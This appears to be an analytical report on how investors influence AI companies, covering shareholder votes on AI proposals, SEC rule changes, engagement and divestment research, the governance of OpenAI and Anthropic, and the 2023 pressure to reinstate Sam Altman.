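At Meta, a similar proposal on AI data won 10.2% of the vote, but founder-held shares carry 60.8% of the votes. If the holders voted all of those shares against it, the proposal won at least 26% of the other votes, and more if some other shareholders did not vote.

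Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from returning to the ballot. Alphabet's shareholders voted on AI data in both 2025 and 2026, so under the SEC's rule the proposal needed 15% of the vote in 2026 to be protected from exclusion. The rule counts the founders' votes, so Alphabet could probably leave the proposal off its 2027 ballot even though nearly a third of the independent vote supported it.

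### Why another study found 30%

The research firm Morningstar found a much higher average. IPE (2025), a magazine for pension investors, reports that 15 AI proposals at US-listed companies in the 2024 and 2025 voting years averaged 30% adjusted support, almost double the 16% for 400 environmental and social proposals in 2024. IPE does not define "adjusted", but it probably means that Morningstar left out insiders' votes. This can change the figure substantially. In the Alphabet case, the same result was 12% of all votes and 31% of independent votes.

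The samples also differ. Morningstar included Apple, Microsoft, Netflix, Chipotle and Warner Bros Discovery as well as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the three companies in the Glass Lewis average. Those three hold their meetings in late May and early June, but IPE's chart of the Morningstar data is dated 20 May 2025. Morningstar's average therefore almost certainly leaves out their 2025 votes, when support at the three fell to 9.8%. Its 30% is best compared with Glass Lewis's 21.4% for 2024.

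Majority Action's figures for the whole 2025 season cover 18 AI proposals. Ten won independent support of 20% or less, eight won more than 20%, and five of those eight won more than 30%.

### Why support is low

Average support probably fell from 2025 to 2026 because new proposals were less popular, not because shareholders changed their minds. One new proposal, which asked Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers, won 0.001%. Support changed little where shareholders voted on the same proposal in both years. Support for the AI data proposal went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. At Amazon, support for a request to report how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets fell from 20.1% to 18.4%.

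How a proposal is drafted matters. The proposals in the Alphabet table went to the same shareholders on the same day, yet independent support for the AI proposals ranged from 4% to 31%. The proposal on the audit committee came from the Canadian non-profit SHARE. Alphabet replied that it had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and Glass Lewis adds that investors may worry about overloading audit committees. A shareholder who wanted better oversight of AI could reasonably have voted against this proposal.

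Trust in boards is another possible reason. Managers who opposed the proposals in Morningstar's study tended to say that they already had enough information, that the company was handling the risks, or that the request was too prescriptive. These explanations may be sincere, but managers who feared a political fight would probably give the same ones.

That fear would have some basis in the United States. Majority Action describes intense scrutiny of environmental and social investing. This includes an antitrust investigation of the two main voting advisers, including Glass Lewis, and a presidential order in December 2025 to curb such firms' influence. In the Morningstar study, European managers supported more than 75% of the AI proposals on average, while American managers supported 30%. Political pressure could explain part of that gap, but so could European law, which Majority Action says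 gives investors more room to consider social harm.

The investigation and the order both came between the 2025 and 2026 meetings, but support for the repeated proposals held steady, which suggests that this latest pressure changed few votes. Earlier pressure may already have reduced support. Average support for the New York City funds' proposals on all topics fell from 21% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, so some of that year's fall in support for AI proposals probably had little to do with AI.

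The simplest explanation for the low support is that the managers with the most votes have shown little interest. BlackRock supported one of Morningstar's 15 proposals, and State Street and Vanguard supported none. Based on the holdings they reported in early 2024, BlackRock and Vanguard would have about 18% of the independent votes cast on Alphabet's AI data proposal. If both voted against it, switching their votes would have raised independent support from 31% to nearly half. A pension fund that wants these proposals to do better could therefore achieve more by persuading its own asset managers to vote for them than by filing another.

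### The US rules are changing

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff first. If the staff agreed, they sent a no-action letter, in which they said they would not recommend action against the company. The law did not require this letter, but companies typically excluded a proposal only after getting one, according to the law firm Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process for 2026 Proxy Season* (2025). On 17 November 2025 the SEC announced that it would stop giving substantive answers to these requests, except on whether a proposal was proper under state law. The staff cited limited resources, Ballotpedia reports.

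The SEC staff's review had affected which shareholder proposals reached Amazon's ballot. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals on various topics. The staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, when the SEC no longer judged Amazon's reasons, the company tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Some of the seven may have deserved exclusion.

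But Amazon was not typical. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice in each year, and Meta filed none in 2026. Across the market, Glass Lewis found significantly fewer exclusions by the middle of the 2026 season. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that the change "did not create the chaos that many feared" and points out that shareholders filed only six lawsuits over exclusions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. The low number of exclusions is better evidence for his view than the low number of lawsuits, because going to court costs far more than writing to the SEC, and many shareholders with a good case may have given up.

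The SEC had presented the change as a measure for one season, but on 14 August 2026 it completed its withdrawal from these reviews (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent the White House a proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8, according to As You Sow (2026), a non-profit that files shareholder proposals and opposes the plan. The federal agenda scheduled the proposal to be published for public comment in October 2026. The rule stays in force unless the SEC makes a final decision to remove it.

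Atkins believes that the rule exceeds the SEC's authority and intrudes on state law. Ballotpedia explains that without it, companies would have no federal duty to put shareholders' proposals to a vote, and disputes would go to the state where the company is incorporated. A company's choice of state would then matter more to investors. Kumar and colleagues found that several large investors, including Capital Group and Dodge & Cox, had already begun to look harder at companies' plans to move their legal home.

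Shareholders would still elect directors, so funds that now support AI proposals might use those votes instead. Under its April 2026 policy, CalPERS may oppose the board chair, members of the governance committee or long-serving directors at a company that has abused the exclusion process. It may also campaign for other shareholders to do the same.

Dual-class shares protect directors as well. Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, won re-election in 2026 with 85% of the vote, the lowest of any Alphabet director. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that he would have received about 54% without Class B shares.

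## Whether investor pressure changes how AI is built

Besides voting, investors could affect AI by persuading managers, withholding funding or attaching terms to it, or lobbying for laws. Each route depends on different conditions.

| Route | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Persuading management | Managers see a benefit or fear for the company's reputation, and can afford the change |
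| Replacing directors | Investors have enough votes and agree on who should go |
| Refusing or withdrawing capital | Other investors don't supply the money instead |
| Setting terms for a private company | The company needs this investor's money, and the investor enforces the terms later |
| Lobbying for law | Legislators listen, and the law covers the company |

Most research on these routes is about climate, pollution and corporate governance, so it carries over to AI only in part.

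### How often persuasion succeeds

Karakaş (2015), in *Active Ownership*, summarises a study with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large institutional investor's attempts to change 613 US public companies between 1999 and 2009. Of the 2,152 engagement sequences the researchers examined, 18% succeeded, meaning that the company made the change the investor had proposed. The success rate was 24% for corporate governance requests and 13% for environmental and social ones. Successful engagements took nearly a year and a half on average from the first contact.

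Some AI requests, such as asking a board to make a committee responsible for AI, resemble those in the governance group. Requests to delay a product or pay for more testing are closer to the environmental and social group, because they cost the company money. For these, 13% is probably the better guide, and it may be too high for a company racing its competitors. Because a frontier developer can release several models in a year and a half, investors would do better to ask for a lasting testing process than for changes to one model.

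Companies agreed to investors' requests more often when they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to change. Investors also had more success when they worked with other investors or stakeholders, especially on environmental and social requests. This is a reason for pension funds to approach AI companies together.

The study cannot fully establish that investors caused the changes, since some companies may have planned them anyway. In the year after a successful engagement, share returns were 7.1% higher than those of companies of similar size, while unsuccessful engagements had no detectable effect. Persuasion may have made the companies more valuable, but companies that were already improving may also have been more willing to agree.

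### Selling shares and refusing money

When an investor sells shares in an AI company, another investor buys them, and the company's cash doesn't change. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, explain that the sale can still hurt the company if it lowers the share price. A lower price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors for new money, so fewer projects are worth funding.

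Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the size of this effect from how much money socially conscious investors control, what fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. In the United States, these investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The two groups of shares move closely together, so other investors need little incentive to swap one for the other. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore estimate that the cost of capital rises by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or about $440,000 a year for a company with $10 billion of capital.

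A trade group's much higher estimate of the money involved raises the effect to 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. The same company would then pay $8 million a year, still small compared with the cost of building advanced AI. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices changed little when companies joined or left a social index.

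A boycott of AI shares might have a somewhat larger effect, because investors would struggle to replace the few huge companies that dominate the industry. But it would need investors willing to join, and Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutional investors in which 96% said they were actively investing in AI opportunities.

Refusing to provide new money is different, because the company goes without that money unless another investor provides it. Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to do so whenever a project is profitable. Replacement funding is less certain for frontier developers, which have raised tens of billions of dollars in single funding rounds. Few investors can supply sums that large, so a joint refusal by several sovereign wealth funds might slow a developer down, though a refusal by one fund probably would not.

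Berk and van Binsbergen see more promise in funding useful projects that ordinary investors would reject as unprofitable. In AI, that could mean safety research or independent testing that no customer will pay for. Temasek, Singapore's state investor, has backed Resaro, which independently checks AI systems. By Berk and van Binsbergen's reasoning, the investment made a difference only if others would not have funded Resaro on similar terms.

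### Selling compared with voting

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, use a mathematical model to compare selling shares with voting them. In the model, a company causes harm *h* unless it pays a cost *d* to become clean, and society benefits from the change if *h* is greater than *d*. Shareholders may give some weight, λ, to other people's welfare. In simplified form, a shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes for the clean option if:

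λ × (h − d) > s × d

Suppose the harm is $100 million, the cost is $40 million and every shareholder has a λ of 0.05. The left side is then $3 million. A saver who owns a millionth of the company would lose $40 and would vote for the change. A founder who owns 10% would lose $4 million and would vote against it, despite caring just as much about other people. In this model, small, diversified shareholders are therefore the best voters on social questions.

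The published version of *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) concludes that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others. Selling shares does worse because it lowers the price, which attracts buyers who don't care. If 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies become clean. Selling works better than voting only when most investors are purely selfish, and even then it generally falls short of the best outcome. In the earlier article, Broccardo and colleagues say that boycotts may be better at changing what people care about, an effect their calculations leave out.

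Three of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that the vote is binding, but most US votes on AI are advisory. The second is that everyone knows how large the harm is, but shareholders who care equally about other people can disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous. The third is that no single person controls the result. Broccardo and colleagues name Mark Zuckerberg's majority of votes at Facebook, now Meta, as a case where the voting approach is not feasible, and they say the same of privately held companies. Their argument for voting is therefore more relevant to Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder has a majority.

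### A coalition that asked for AI principles

Evidence on AI itself comes from a coalition of investors and civil society groups that began in September 2022. Its organiser, the World Benchmarking Alliance, is a non-profit that ranks companies on their contribution to the United Nations' development goals. The World Economic Forum's playbook presents the coalition as an example of productive engagement. It reports that 19 of 200 technology companies had published their first AI principles, and that coalition members had contacted all 19.

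Members' contact with all 19 companies is weak evidence that investor pressure led them to publish principles. Members focused on companies that had no principles, which were the only ones that could publish a first set. Many of the 19 might have done so anyway, especially as ChatGPT came out two months after the coalition's launch.

The count of 19 is also too high. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) counts 33 companies with principles in 2021 and 52 in September 2023, but the first ranking covered 150 companies and the second 200. Five of the 19 were new to the ranking. The Alliance's table dates the principles of four of those five (Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks and NXP) to 2021, before the coalition existed, so the count should be at most 15.

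The Alliance did not report a comparison group, but its figures allow a rough comparison. Of the original 150 companies, 117 had no published AI principles in 2021, and investors approached 44 companies, mostly or entirely from that group. If all 14 of the original companies that later published principles were among the 44, then 32% of the approached companies published them and none of the other 73 or so did.

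A rate of exactly zero is suspicious. In the year when ChatGPT made AI a concern for almost every technology company, at least a few of the 73 should have published principles unprompted. The gap may be this large because investors picked companies that were already close to publishing, or because members counted looser forms of contact as outreach. In a fair test, investors would have chosen at random which companies to approach first.

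The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that some companies said privately that the coalition had prompted or sped up their decision to publish. The coalition probably led some companies to disclose sooner, but the size of its effect is unknown.

Progress has since slowed. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that nine companies reported AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024, even though the coalition had grown from 34 investors in 2023 to 64. The most willing companies may have already published their principles, or public and political pressure may have eased. Either explanation suggests that adding investors does not reliably lead to more change.

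Publishing principles also does not show that a company has changed how it builds AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that only eight of the 52 companies with published principles in 2023 explained how they put them into practice. From 2024 the coalition therefore asked for more, including proof of implementation and assessments of AI's effects on human rights. The number of companies with AI governance structures such as ethics committees rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, but the coalition still found large gaps in what companies disclosed about their practices.

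By November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies that investors had approached since 2022 had responded in some way, and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft engaged actively, giving investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. Investors had little access to several of the companies with the most influence over AI. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta had a poor record of engagement, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was unresponsive.

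Microsoft also provides the best example of a request that led to action. After shareholders raised concerns that government agencies were using its products to violate human rights, Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate and published the findings. The World Benchmarking Alliance praises the assessment but doesn't say whether Microsoft changed any product because of it.

The coalition now recommends escalating through shareholder proposals, talks with boards and public lists of companies that do not respond. According to Majority Action, the asset manager Federated Hermes concentrates on small and medium-sized companies, where it has better access to managers, and on makers of application software. This focus may improve how businesses use AI, but it would have little direct effect on how frontier developers train their models.

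### Lobbying for law

A law can bind companies that ignore their shareholders, and it can also cover private companies. The World Economic Forum's playbook cites a statement on the EU's AI Act signed by 149 investors with $1.66 trillion in assets. They called for strong regulation while acknowledging AI's potential benefits. The statement added investor support to a law that the European Commission had already proposed, but the playbook contains no evidence that it changed the law's text.

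Temasek had closer access to policymakers. Its deputy chief executive, Chia Song Hwee, served on a Singaporean government council on the ethical use of AI and data, which draws up guidelines for the private sector. Its AI team helped develop one of the first professional certifications in AI ethics, and Temasek supports the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes standard tests for AI systems. A foreign pension fund could not easily get similar access, because the Singaporean government owns Temasek. Temasek invests in companies that the guidelines affect, so its advice could favour rules that suit its portfolio.

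Investors also lobby against AI laws. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill. Lobbying may be investors' most far-reaching way to influence how AI is built, but those with the largest stakes in AI developers often have the strongest reasons to oppose strict rules.

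### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have given the power to choose most directors to bodies other than their investors.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received the right to appoint and replace the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation held about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27% but did not gain control of the board.

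Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust's published design let them elect a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. Investors from that year's funding round onwards could elect one director. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also weaken this safeguard by changing the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A single cautious investor could do little to strengthen it.

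Several organisations whose staff contributed to the playbook have invested in Anthropic. The company named the Qatar Investment Authority and Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the investors in its $13 billion funding round of September 2025. It named the Qatari fund again in its $30 billion round of February 2026, along with Temasek. The company did not mention any safety terms in either announcement. Investors may have negotiated some in private, but outsiders cannot check. Each investor had limited bargaining power, because Anthropic had dozens of others. A fund that made stricter testing a condition could have lost its place to one that did not.

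### The pressure to bring back Sam Altman

Investors can sometimes influence a board they do not elect. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Microsoft and venture investors, including Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return.

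They had other leverage. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

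The employees' threat may have mattered more than anything investors said, but Microsoft's job offer made the threat more credible. Formal control did not protect the board from people who could take away its staff, money and computers. The same pressure could in principle push a developer towards caution, but only if employees and major investors wanted that at the same time.

A later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so this was not a clear case of investors defeating a safety decision. Still, it is a reason not to assume that stronger investors would make AI safer, because in the most dramatic use of investor pressure on a frontier developer, investors wanted to protect the company's leadership and value.

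### Should diversified owners want caution?

The strongest argument that investors should favour caution is that large funds own a small part of almost every company. Suppose an AI developer gains $10 billion in value by rushing out a model, and the resulting fraud and cyberattacks cost other companies $30 billion. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $100 million from the developer and loses $300 million elsewhere. It should want the developer to wait, even if it cares only about money. According to Majority Action, the British pension manager Railpen reasons similarly when it treats AI as a risk to the whole economy.

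The fund would also have a reason to act alone. In this example, preventing the release would save it $200 million. A $1 million campaign would be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.5% chance of success, even though other investors would benefit without contributing.

But the same reasoning can favour speed. If the new model raised profits at other companies by $30 billion, the fund would want it sooner. In the survey Majority Action cites, 75% of institutions expected AI to bring a "profound increase in economic productivity". The argument also leaves out harm to people who own few shares. If AI replaces workers, profits may rise across the portfolio while the pension fund's members lose their jobs. Broccardo and colleagues leave this kind of financial self-interest out of their model because they want to study harms that also affect people who do not invest. Diversified ownership therefore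 gives investors the clearest reason for caution when a disaster could damage the whole economy, but that is also the risk they find hardest to estimate.

One argument against relying on investors is that asset managers compete on returns, and clients may leave one that misses a boom in AI shares. Few managers have the expertise to judge a frontier model's safety tests. Many also doubt they have a mandate to try, particularly in the United States, where Majority Action says interpretations of fiduciary duty have narrowed.

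Recent experience supports the sceptics. Raimonde (2026) reports in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from supporting climate and similar proposals. Raimonde also reports that Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that tried to hold companies to their voluntary climate promises, announced it was closing. The group concluded that investor pressure "only works at the margins" without broader legal action. Amy Browne, head of stewardship at the British asset manager CCLA, described the field as "less vocal, more cautious and less ambitious overall" in Investment Week's *CCLA’s Amy Browne on getting creative with stewardship amid the backlash* (2026).

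The World Economic Forum's playbook acknowledges that investors feel the tension between responsible AI and speed to market. It recommends that they shift their expectations towards long-term value. Pension funds are well placed to do this because their secure capital lets them endure short-term losses.

That is a good answer to the problem of impatience, but patience does not give a fund votes at OpenAI or a meeting with Nvidia, or stop a rival from overtaking a developer that slows down. A fund that owned several rivals could press them all to slow down together, but it could face legal trouble. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. An investor could more safely ask each developer for better testing, or ask legislators to require it of every developer.
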